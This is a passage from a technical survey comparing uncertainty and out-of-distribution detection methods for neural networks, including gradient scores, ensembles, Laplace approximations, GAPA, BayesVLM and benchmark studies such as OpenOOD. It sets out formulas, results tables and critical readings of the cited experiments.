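| MonoViT, KITTI | Computer-generated roads | 68.0% | 97.5% |
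| Monodepth2, NYU | Outdoor scenes | 56.4% | 74.8% |

The mirror difference distinguishes living rooms from roads, but it is close to chance at detecting Indian roads as unfamiliar. It also misses images on which the network performs badly. Monodepth2's average relative error was 0.090 on KITTI and 0.305 on the computer-generated roads, yet the mirror difference classified 82% of those roads as familiar at the usual threshold. This comparison did not include the gradient score. Since the gradient score multiplies the mirror difference by a sensitivity, it probably misses many of the same images, unless the sensitivity is higher for unfamiliar scenes.

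Riedlinger and colleagues list OOD detection as an open question for their method, partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to define it for object detectors. For example, a familiar street may contain one unfamiliar animal. If the detector draws no box around the animal, the method has no prediction from which to compute a gradient, so it can't flag the animal. If the detector does draw a box, the second model assesses it using rules learned from familiar objects, which may not hold for the animal.

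## Comparison with ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Ensembles and Bayesian approximations produce several plausible versions of a network, or a distribution over them, and directly measure how much the predictions disagree. These methods all need something a user with only a finished network may lack, such as the training data, a substitute for it, or a network trained in a particular way.

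### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained from scratch on the same data. The networks differ because each starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities, and the mutual information measures their disagreement. An ensemble of five requires five training runs, and five forward passes for every new input.

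An ensemble's members can end up far apart in weight space, whereas most other Bayesian approximations stay close to one trained network. But an ensemble shows what a training procedure tends to produce, not how certain the particular network a user downloaded is. If the user doesn't know how the developer trained that network, networks the user trains may disagree with it for reasons other than a lack of data.

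Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It runs the network several times on the same input, switching off a different random set of units each time, and treats the outputs as predictions from different models. Training with dropout minimises the average loss over all these thinned networks, so they should fit the training data reasonably well. If dropout is added only after training, they may not.

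The earlier formula for the variance under dropout depends on the dropout rate, the weights and the features, but not on the number of training examples. If ten times as much data led to the same weights, the estimated uncertainty would stay the same, whereas a true posterior would narrow.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, use it for models that compare images with text. For an ordinary classifier, it has seven steps:

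1. Interpret training as a search for the most plausible weights. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the data, and weight decay corresponds to a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for every weight. The trained weights θ* then maximise the posterior.
2. Expand the log posterior around θ* to second order. The first-order term is zero at a maximum, which leaves
$$\ln p(\theta\mid D) \approx \ln p(\theta^*\mid D) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top (H+\lambda I)(\theta-\theta^*)$$
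where *H*, the curvature, contains the second derivatives of the total training loss.
3. Take the exponential. The result is a normal distribution with mean θ* and covariance $\Sigma = (H+\lambda I)^{-1}$.
4. Replace *H* with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature:
$$H \approx \sum_n J_n^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_n)-p_n p_n^\top\big)J_n$$
Here $J_n$ contains the rates at which the logits for training example *n* change with the weights, and $p_n$ contains the predicted probabilities.
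5. Make the matrix manageable by keeping only the last layer, only the diagonal, or a product of two small matrices for each layer (a Kronecker factorisation).
6. Choose λ, either from the weight decay used in training or by testing which value explains the data best.
7. For a new input, compute the covariance of its logits, $J\Sigma J^\top$, and average the softmax probabilities over this distribution.

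The matrix in the fourth step doesn't depend on the labels, so unlabelled training inputs are enough unless the user wants to tune λ. Restricting the method to the last layer saves much memory. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, that layer has 5,130 weights, so its covariance matrix has about 26 million entries, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁴ for the whole network.

Suppose a two-class network has two features and no bias term. All 100 training images have the features (1, 0), and 90 of them belong to the first class. With λ = 1, the trained weights are about (2, 0). The network therefore gives the first class a probability of 0.88 both for a familiar image with features (1, 0) and for an unfamiliar one with features (1, 2).

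The Laplace approximation distinguishes the two images. Each training image adds $p(1-p)$, or 0.106, to the curvature for the first weight, so this weight has a variance of 1/(10.6 + 1) = 0.087. The data says nothing about the second weight, which keeps its prior variance of 1. The logit therefore has a variance of 0.087 for the familiar image and 0.087 + 2² × 1 = 4.09 for the unfamiliar one. With two classes, a standard formula approximates the average probability as

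$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, *z* the logit and *v* its variance. This gives 0.88 for the familiar image and 0.77 for the unfamiliar one.

The same formula limits the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues found far from the training data. When all the features grow by the same factor, the logit and its standard deviation also grow by that factor, so the probability levels off. For the unfamiliar image, it approaches 0.83 instead of 1. But in the direction of the training images, (1, 0), the probability still rises above 0.9999, because the data determined that weight well.

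### SCOD and QUAM

SCOD, the method in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, covers more than the last layer by keeping only the directions in weight space with the largest curvature. It finds them approximately in one pass through the training data, using small random summaries of the curvature matrix called sketches. Let $u_i$ be these directions and $s_i$ their curvatures, and set the prior variance to 1. For an output with gradient *g*, the variance is then

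$$g^\top\Sigma\, g \approx \|g\|^2 - \sum_i \frac{s_i}{1+s_i}\,(u_i^\top g)^2$$

The first term is the data-free squared gradient norm. The sum subtracts the part of the gradient that lies in directions the training data determined. In the earlier example with a curvature of 100 in one direction, the familiar input's value falls from 9 to 0.09 and the unfamiliar input's stays at 4, so the unfamiliar input now correctly has the higher value.

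The correction takes a lot of memory. Storing 100 directions for a ResNet-18 takes 1.1 billion numbers, or 4.4 GB at 32-bit precision, and the CIFAR-10 training images could determine up to 450,000.

For each test input, QUAM, by Schweighofer and colleagues, starts from the trained weights and searches for other weights that fit the training data almost as well but change the prediction for that input as much as possible. If it finds weights that give a different prediction, the training data does not determine the answer for that input. Wang and Ji note that this search can reach separate peaks of the posterior, which the Laplace approximation ignores. But each search takes many training steps, so QUAM needs the training data at test time and far more computation per input than the other methods.

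### Gaussian-process activations

Gaussian-process activations (GAPA) leave the weights fixed and attach uncertainty to the activations. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its variance is low near points where the function's value is known and rises with distance from them. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, apply it in four steps:

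1. Run the training inputs through the network once and store the values that enter the activation functions of a chosen layer.
2. Group the stored vectors into clusters and keep only the centres.
3. For a new input, find the 50 nearest centres and calculate a variance for each unit in the layer.
4. Carry the variances forward to the logits, multiplying them by the squared weights in linear layers and by the squared slope in activation functions.

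The mean of each Gaussian process equals the original activation function, so the predicted class never changes. With a single stored vector at distance *d*, the variance is

$$c^2\big(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\big)$$

where *c* and ℓ set the scale. If both are 1, the variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier version, which treats each unit of the first layer separately. Suppose the stored vectors for two units are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a new input produces (0, 1). Each unit's value appears in the stored vectors, but the combination does not. The 2025 version gives a variance of about zero, while the 2026 version gives 0.46 because it measures distance between whole vectors.

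It is debatable whether GAPA's variance is epistemic uncertainty. A ReLU's output is known exactly for any given value, so the variance measures distance from the stored data. This makes GAPA closely related to nearest-neighbour detection, though it also accounts for how strongly the activations affect the output.

The stored data also determines what counts as familiar. Bergna and colleagues attached GAPA to the language model Llama 3.2 3B and stored about 12 million activation vectors from Wikipedia articles. GAPA's score distinguished other Wikipedia articles from general web text better than the entropy of the model's predictions did, even when they used the test data to choose the best temperature for the entropy. But they acknowledge that the web text was probably not OOD for Llama, which suggests that the score detected departures from the Wikipedia sample rather than gaps in the model's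 knowledge.

### BayesVLM

BayesVLM (Baumann et al., ICLR 2026) is a Laplace approximation for vision-language models such as CLIP, which convert images and captions into vectors. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of texts that describe the classes. Baumann and colleagues apply BayesVLM only to the last linear layer of the image encoder and of the text encoder.

CLIP's training loss compares each image with every caption in a batch, so the training examples aren't independent, as a standard likelihood assumes. Baumann and colleagues get around this by holding the text vectors fixed when they compute the curvature for images, and the other way round. With φ for the features that enter the last image layer, the covariance of the image vector is

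$$\big(\phi^\top \tilde A^{-1}\phi\big)\,\tilde B^{-1}$$

where $\tilde A$ summarises the features of the sample images, $\tilde B$ summarises how the loss depends on the image vectors, and both include the prior. Only the number in brackets depends on the new image. It is large when the features point in directions that are rare in the sample, much like a Mahalanobis distance. With isotropic covariance, it would be proportional to the squared length of the features.

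BayesVLM can use a small sample of the training data or a substitute for it. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, Baumann and colleagues used 327,680 image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, less than 0.1% of the model's training set. In a separate test, they replaced these with image-caption pairs from CC12M. For SigLIP, which Google trained on private data, they used LAION-400M as the substitute. They also used 1,097 labelled ImageNet images to set how strongly the sample should count.

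### What each method requires

The table compares the requirements of these methods with those of two data-free scores.

| Method | Needed besides the network | One-off cost | Cost per test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGrad, last layer only | Nothing | None | One forward pass |
| Full REGrad | Nothing, if the user adopts default settings | None | 101 forward passes and at least one backward pass per class |
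| Deep ensemble of *M* networks | Labelled training data and the training procedure | *M* trainings | *M* forward passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout during training | None after training | Several forward passes, often dozens |
| Laplace, last layer | Training inputs, and labels to tune λ | One forward pass over the data and a matrix inversion | About one forward pass |
| SCOD | Training inputs | One pass over the data with gradients | One forward pass and one backward pass per class |
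| QUAM | Labelled training data | None | A search with many training steps |
| GAPA | Training inputs or a substitute | One forward pass over the data, then clustering | One forward pass and a nearest-neighbour search |
| BayesVLM | A sample of image-caption pairs and some labelled images | One forward pass over the sample and the curvature calculation | Up to 5% more time than CLIP alone |

Several Bayesian methods take little computation at test time, often less than a full gradient score. Wang and Ji scored 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 22.6 seconds with a last-layer Laplace approximation and in 75.9 seconds with full REGrad. When suitable data is available, the case for a data-free score depends more on how well it works than on its speed.

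### REGrad against a Laplace approximation

Wang and Ji compared REGrad with a last-layer Laplace approximation on the same networks. The table gives the AUROC for detecting OOD images.

| Trained on | OOD images | Laplace, last layer | REGrad, last layer only | Full REGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 97.9% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.9% | 89.9% | 92.3% |
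| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86.8% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | – | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 80.1% | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 76.5% | 76.9% | 79.1% |

Full REGrad did better on all eight pairs, with an average AUROC of 91.1% compared with 87.6%. Averaging AUROC and AUPR together, Wang and Ji report 94.56% for REGrad and 92.81% for Laplace on the networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 85.91% and 80.65% on the other two.

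One of the Laplace results looks wrong. On the network trained on house numbers, Laplace's AUROC is 80.7% for CIFAR-10 but 88.8% for CIFAR-100. For every other method, the two values differ by at most 1.5 points, and Laplace's AUPR is slightly higher for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100. If the true AUROC for CIFAR-10 is about 89%, REGrad's average lead falls from 3.5 to 2.5 points.

REGrad's lead over Laplace also depends on using all layers. Excluding the suspicious pair and the pair with no last-layer result leaves six pairs. On these, last-layer REGrad averages 89.9% and Laplace 88.5%, and each does better on three. Access to the training data therefore gave Laplace no clear advantage over a simple formula applied to the same layer.

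The comparison may understate how well Laplace can perform. Wang and Ji tuned REGrad's settings but left Laplace's at the software's defaults. The package they used normally sets λ to 1. Their CIFAR-10 network was trained on 45,000 images with a weight decay of 0.0005. Because training minimises the average loss rather than the total, these values imply a λ of 45,000 × 0.0005 = 22.5. The default would therefore make the prior variance more than 20 times as large as the training procedure implies. It isn't clear that correcting this would improve detection, but a fair test would tune both methods or neither.

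Wang and Ji suggest that the Laplace approximation is limited by its single normal distribution and by the simplified covariance that large networks require. They computed the full covariance matrix for the last layer, so their only simplification of the covariance was to ignore the other layers.

REGrad also had a higher average rAULC than Laplace (0.904 compared with 0.874), though plain entropy did almost as well as REGrad. Wang and Ji used only Laplace's epistemic uncertainty for this test. The entropy of Laplace's averaged prediction, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty, might have done better.

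Laplace did worst of the 12 methods at choosing images to label, averaging 44.1% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for REGrad. Even NEGrad, which consists only of numerical error, did better, so either the approximation or its default settings worked poorly with these small training sets.

### Comparisons with deep ensembles

Few studies compare data-free scores with deep ensembles, especially on classifiers. Wang and Ji include no ensemble. In depth estimation, the gradient score of Hornauer and colleagues ranked errors better than an ensemble on road scenes but worse on indoor scenes. Bergna and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison for classifiers, but they compare an ensemble with only one data-free score, the entropy of a single network.

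The experiments used small networks with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with each dataset serving as the OOD set for the other. The table gives the AUROC for two scores, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the mutual information. It also gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar images, in percentage points.

| Method | MNIST network: entropy | MNIST network: mutual information | Fashion network: entropy | Fashion network: mutual information | ECE, MNIST / Fashion |
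|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.9% | – | 84.6% | – | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.3% | 94.4% | 85.0% | 91.1% | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.6% | 96.2% | 86.3% | 93.8% | 3.8 / 4.1 |
| Laplace, last layer | 92.3% | 92.8% | 84.9% | 71.7% | 0.9 / 1.7 |
| Laplace, all layers | 97.1% | 97.1% | 90.9% | 97.0% | 4.2 / 2.0 |
| GAPA | 96.3% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 99.3% | 1.6 / 0.9 |

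(Bergna and colleagues also print values for the mutual information of the single network. These are left out here because that quantity is zero for every input.)

The ensemble's averaged prediction detected OOD images only slightly better than one network's prediction, by 1.7 points on both datasets. Its mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, did better by 4.3 and 9.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from this disagreement, which a single network's output doesn't contain.

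Extending the Laplace approximation from the last layer to all layers also raised the AUROC of the mutual information from 71.7% to 97.0% with the Fashion-MNIST network. Adding the earlier layers to REGrad improved its AUROC by only about one point, although on different networks. Perhaps gradients in earlier layers are most useful when the curvature shows which directions the training data determined.

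GAPA detected OOD images better than the ensemble in both tests and took 2.1 seconds to the ensemble's 11.9. Bergna and colleagues also tested GAPA on larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images, but did not include an ensemble in that comparison. On a ResNet-44, the AUROC was 93.1% for GAPA, 92.8% for VaLLA (a more elaborate variant of the Laplace approximation), 89.5% for a last-layer Laplace approximation and 88.5% for the single network. On a ResNet-56, the values were 95.3%, 96.0%, 93.4% and 92.4%, in the same order. VaLLA took roughly 100 times as long as GAPA at test time.

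GAPA's lead over the single network was 4.6 points on one network and 2.9 on the other. REGrad's lead over entropy was 3.5 points when distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers with a ResNet-18. These leads come from different networks, but they give no reason to assume that GAPA's stored training data makes it better than a good data-free score. None of these experiments tests a gradient score and an ensemble on the same classifier, so it is unknown how much detection performance a user loses by having only one network.

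### Ranking inputs and correcting probabilities

Averaging over models also changes the predicted probabilities, which a data-free score leaves as they are. One benefit is certain. The negative log-likelihood of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average negative log-likelihood of the individual models, because

$$-\ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\big(-\ln p_m\big)$$

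where $p_m$ is the probability that model *m* gives the correct class. If two models give it 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30 nats, or 1.20 on average. Their averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69.

Averaging doesn't guarantee better calibration, however. The highest probability in an averaged prediction can't exceed the average of the models' highest probabilities, so averaging lowers confidence wherever the models disagree. This helps if the individual models are overconfident. If they are already well calibrated, the average will usually be underconfident, because its confidence falls while its accuracy tends to stay the same or rise. This probably explains why the ensemble's ECE on MNIST was 3.8 points, compared with 0.5 for one network, although the two were almost equally accurate.

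Better detection can therefore come with worse calibration, as it did for the ensemble and GAPA on MNIST. On the CIFAR-10 networks, GAPA had a higher AUROC than a Laplace variant that draws samples, but its negative log-likelihood was worse, at 0.230 compared with 0.200 on the ResNet-44. Bergna and colleagues tested the 2025 version of GAPA only on regression, so their results don't show whether the method is better suited to detection or calibration. Its prediction intervals were better calibrated than those of the best Laplace variant on two of three datasets.

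BayesVLM shows how much a Bayesian method can improve the probabilities of an overconfident model. The table averages the published results for OpenCLIP over seven image datasets.

| Method | ECE, average | ECE, range | Negative log-likelihood, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP alone | 6.2 | 1.5 to 11.5 | 1.09 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.8 | 1.9 to 5.5 | 1.02 |
| BayesVLM, sample of the training data | 2.3 | 0.7 to 4.2 | 1.02 |
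| BayesVLM, substitute data (CC12M) | 2.3 | 0.7 to 3.9 | 1.03 |

BayesVLM had the lowest calibration error, but temperature scaling matched its negative log-likelihood with a single constant fitted to labelled ImageNet images. Much of the improvement may therefore come from lowering confidence in general rather than from identifying uncertain images. BayesVLM also has the effect of raising the temperature for individual images. For example, if the variances of an image vector's entries add up to 21% of its squared length, BayesVLM divides the image's expected similarity to every class by 1.1.

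On average, the substitute data worked about as well as the sample of the original data. It was better on five datasets and clearly worse on one, SUN397, where the ECE rose from 2.1 to 3.9 points. But this was a mild test, because CC12M and LAION-400M are both large collections of captioned web images. A narrower substitute could distort the uncertainty far more, as Grünefeld and colleagues showed in experiments with half of the data or a single topic. Baumann and colleagues list the need for training data as a limitation.

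Baumann and colleagues evaluated BayesVLM on calibration and on choosing which images to label, but they mention OOD detection only as a possible application. In one example, the variance of an image's similarity to a caption generally rose as they covered more of the image with grey squares. Comparing BayesVLM with data-free scores would require an AUROC on unfamiliar images.

Whether probabilities matter depends on the decision. A hospital that can have a specialist check 5% of its scans needs only a ranking, which a data-free score provides. A doctor who would order a biopsy if the chance of cancer exceeds 3% needs a probability. One could use a data-free score to adjust the network's probabilities, for instance by giving suspicious inputs a higher temperature. But the right adjustment depends on how often the network is wrong at each level of the score, and measuring that requires labelled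 examples.

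## How the scores hold up across networks and tests

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduce one of the methods compared, and they usually cover only a few networks. The inventors choose the networks, OOD images and settings, and each choice can change which score does best. Studies that run many methods under one protocol are a better guide to how a score will do on a network that wasn't chosen to suit it.

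### A common protocol: OpenOOD

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard protocol for testing detectors and applies it to nearly 40 methods. It sorts the OOD images into near and far sets.

| In-distribution | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, textures, scenes |
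| ImageNet, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO contains 5,879 hand-selected images. For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues leave out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 scenes because their content overlaps with the CIFAR classes. Otherwise, a detector would lose points for correctly treating those images as familiar.

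"Near" and "far" have different meanings in the CIFAR and ImageNet rows. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test datasets by content, so photographs of objects are near and digits are far. ImageNet has too many varied classes for this, so they sorted its test datasets by how well existing detectors did on each one. Low AUROCs on ImageNet's near sets therefore don't prove that images are harder to detect when they resemble the training data, because those sets were labeled near for being hard.

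Some earlier studies tuned a score's settings on the test images, which makes the results too optimistic. OpenOOD makes tuning fairer by providing separate validation images, including OOD images from classes that don't occur in the test. Someone with only the network has no such images, so results for tuned scores such as ASH, SCALE and GEN may still be too optimistic for that user.

Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every dataset. The type of OOD image also matters. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, the energy score beat the maximum softmax probability only on far-OOD images.

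A second version of the test, called full-spectrum detection, adds altered images of known classes to the in-distribution set, so flagging a blurry photograph of a dog counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues report that this version was much harder for every current approach.

### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

OpenOOD mainly varies the data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) varies the network instead. It tests 21 post-hoc methods on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. The recipes included heavy data augmentation, contrastive losses, and adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. The eight OOD sets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, a collection of artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures, and the five sets that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet.

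Eight of the 21 methods are data-free at their default settings: the maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy score, ODIN, GEN, ASH, SCALE and GradNorm. But Krumpl and colleagues tuned ODIN, GEN, ASH and SCALE on validation images that included OOD examples, because the defaults usually suit the standard training recipe. Anyone relying on the defaults could therefore see larger losses on an unusual network than the study reports.

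Over all networks, accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of only 0.04, although many researchers have assumed that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. For networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.38, mostly because adversarial training lowered both accuracy and AUROC. Above that level, it was −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but −0.08 is so weak that it seems safer to say that accuracy above the standard level is of almost no use for predicting detection.

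The scores behind this average differed greatly. SCALE and ReAct became clearly worse on the most accurate networks, while GEN hardly changed. Training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of images and their labels, compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits. Familiar and unfamiliar images then overlapped more, which particularly hurts scores that depend on a certain pattern of activations. This seems to conflict with OpenOOD's finding that data augmentation improves detection, but both can be true if the effect depends on the kind of augmentation and the score.

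Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each factor accounted for. The type of OOD image accounted for 34%. The combination of network and method accounted for 21%, far more than either the network or the method alone. When they left out the near-OOD images, on which all methods struggled, the combination's share rose to 33%. A ranking of methods on one network is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on another, even if both networks have the same architecture and training images.

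SCALE had the best average rank of the 21 methods, 5.2 (random ranking would average 11), and ASH was also among the leaders. However, both got their best or nearly best results on the standard network, and their results on other networks varied widely. GradNorm also came close to its best results on the standard network, but it was one of the weaker methods overall. This fits its dependence on feature length, which training recipes can easily change. The maximum softmax probability ranked low on average.

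For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM, which need the training data. GEN is the only data-free score they single out as stable on accurate networks, though its settings were tuned. A user should therefore find out how a downloaded network was trained before relying on SCALE or ASH.

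### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

The same study tested whether methods detect unfamiliar images or merely predictions that are likely to be wrong. Krumpl and colleagues split the familiar images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then compared each group with the OOD images. The table gives the average AUROC for three methods. GRAM compares correlations between channels, at many layers, with those found on the training data.

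| Method | Correct against wrong predictions | Correct predictions against OOD | Wrong predictions against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM was no better than chance at detecting the network's mistakes, but it detected unfamiliar images equally well in both comparisons. The maximum softmax probability was good at detecting mistakes, but it often failed to distinguish familiar images that the network got wrong from unfamiliar ones.

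The split may also partly explain why accuracy and detection seemed correlated in earlier studies, many of which used the maximum softmax probability. The overall AUROC is the average of the last two columns, weighted by the share of correct and wrong predictions. At 76% accuracy, the maximum softmax probability would have an overall AUROC of about 85.2%. If accuracy rose to 81% and nothing else changed, the AUROC would rise to 86.3%, although the score would be no better at recognising unfamiliar images. The same increase in accuracy would not change the AUROC for GRAM.

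### Predicting which score suits a network

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* examines whether the network itself can be used to predict which scores will work. It covers convolutional networks and vision transformers, three training methods and four sets of familiar images. It groups the OOD sets by their distance from the familiar images, as measured by CLIP, so a set's group depends on which familiar images are used. House numbers, for example, are at a medium distance from CIFAR but far from Tiny ImageNet.

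Simple scores based on the probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar images for both types of network. The best scores for detecting OOD images depended on the type of network. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on OOD images similar to the training data, and methods that use the geometry of the features became more competitive on less similar ones. On vision transformers, the best methods mainly measured what remains of the features after projecting them onto the main directions of the training data.

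These differences were related to neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the points spread out evenly, and the class weights line up with them. Scores that compare features with class centres or boundaries did better when the collapse was stronger, and gradient scores were more competitive when it was weaker. Gradient scores may therefore be useful when collapse is weaker, although this comparison doesn't show how well they do there in absolute terms.

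The study then trained a model that uses eight measurements of neural collapse to recommend a shortlist of scores. When the model was trained on one architecture, VGG-13, and applied to another, ResNet-18, its shortlists reduced the gap to the best available score by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score. This comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best score on the list. A longer list is more likely to include a good score, whatever the network, and a user without OOD examples wouldn't know which score to pick.

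Five of the eight measurements also require features of the training images. The other three describe the lengths and angles of the class weights, which anyone can compute from a finished network. If those three were enough, even a user without data would have a better basis for choosing between scores than a general ranking.

### Unfamiliar marks that detectors miss

The network also affects which unfamiliar details a method detects. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on images with unexpected marks, such as ink on photographs of skin. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

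Anthony and colleagues found that marks were usually easier to detect when they looked more like the training images, the reverse of what one might expect. On a network that classifies reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The effect remained when they digitally recoloured colour charts in some of the photographs to rule out other differences between the images.

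Anthony and colleagues showed with chest X-rays that the appearance of the object a network is trained to recognise affects which unfamiliar features are easy to detect. The network was trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, and bright squares added to the image were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect.

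When the marks differed in colour from the lesions, the average AUROC on the two collections of real skin photographs fell by 7.1 points for methods based on hidden features, but by only 1.5 points for methods based on the output or penultimate layer. The table gives AUROCs for three methods on the ink test and on two tests with industrial products whose OOD images also show ink marks.

| Method | Skin, similar / different colour | Pills, similar / different | Metal nuts, similar / different |
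|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 86% / 70% | 93% / 86% | 71% / 37% |
| Maximum softmax probability | – | 78% / 78% | 59% / 45% |
| GradNorm | 76% / 72% | 80% / 79% | 60% / 60% |

(For GradNorm, Anthony and colleagues cite a training method of the same name from 2018. That method doesn't score inputs, so the results are presumably for the score by Huang and colleagues.)

GradNorm was less sensitive to colour than the nearest-neighbour method, but on the metal nuts it was only a little better than chance for either colour. The industrial tests are small, with 18 OOD images for pills and 16 for nuts, so a few images can change an AUROC considerably. All the figures use each method's best settings, which a user could not have identified in advance.

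Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how feature-based methods measure distance. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, gives less weight to directions in which the features of familiar images vary a lot. Changing the marks' colour mostly moved the features along these directions, so even a large colour difference added little to the distance. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour reduced the gap, but finding them required OOD images sorted by colour, so a data-free method can't do this.

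The missed images matter in practice because the network's accuracy was 20 points lower on lesions with purple ink, and 9 points lower on those with black ink, than on familiar images. A method that worked well on red ink could miss many of these images.

### Do larger networks make the choice of detector less important?

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) suggest in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* that the choice of method matters less with large pre-trained networks. They compared two detectors that use the network's features, on 59 combinations of network and task (51 for images and 8 for text).

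The first is a Mahalanobis distance to the average of all familiar inputs, without separate classes. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features. By learning to remove noise, the model learns in which direction typical features lie. ReSCOPED uses this to judge whether a new input's features look typical of their surroundings. The table gives AUROCs for DINOv3, a family of image networks, and Qwen3, a family of language models.

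| Test | Network | Mahalanobis distance | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ImageNet classes, near OOD | DINOv3 small | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, near OOD | DINOv3 base | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, near OOD | DINOv3 large | 88.7% | 88.2% |
| Film reviews against other text | Qwen3 0.6B | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Film reviews against other text | Qwen3 1.7B | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Film reviews against other text | Qwen3 4B | 95.1% | 94.9% |

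On ImageNet, the gap between the two detectors shrinks from 9.3 points to 0.5 as the network grows, and both detectors improve. But the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers falls slightly, from 99.7% with the small network to 98.3% with the large one. The comparison covers only two detectors, and Barkley and colleagues acknowledge that others might not converge in the same way.

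Both detectors learn from a sample of unlabelled in-distribution data, so the result doesn't extend to data-free scores. A network trained on a huge collection of photographs has probably processed images similar to both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The user decides to count CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and the detector learns that decision from the sample. A score computed only from the network and one image can't reflect it. As networks train on broader data, this kind of OOD detection may become easier with a sample but less meaningful without one.

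### Regret as a test of epistemic uncertainty

All of these studies rank methods by how well they separate datasets or find mistakes. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue that separating datasets well isn't evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty, though researchers often treat it that way. They propose a more direct test.

They start from the network's expected loss on an input. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because even the best possible prediction can't remove the randomness in the label. The rest is what they call the regret, the extra loss that comes from not knowing the true probabilities. If the true probabilities are $p^*$ and the network predicts $q$, the usual logarithmic loss splits into

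$$\underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k \ln q_k}_{\text{expected loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p^*_k}_{\text{unavoidable loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k p^*_k \ln \frac{p^*_k}{q_k}}_{\text{regret}}$$

For a Bayesian model, the mutual information introduced at the beginning equals the regret averaged over the model's posterior. So a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high where the actual regret is high.

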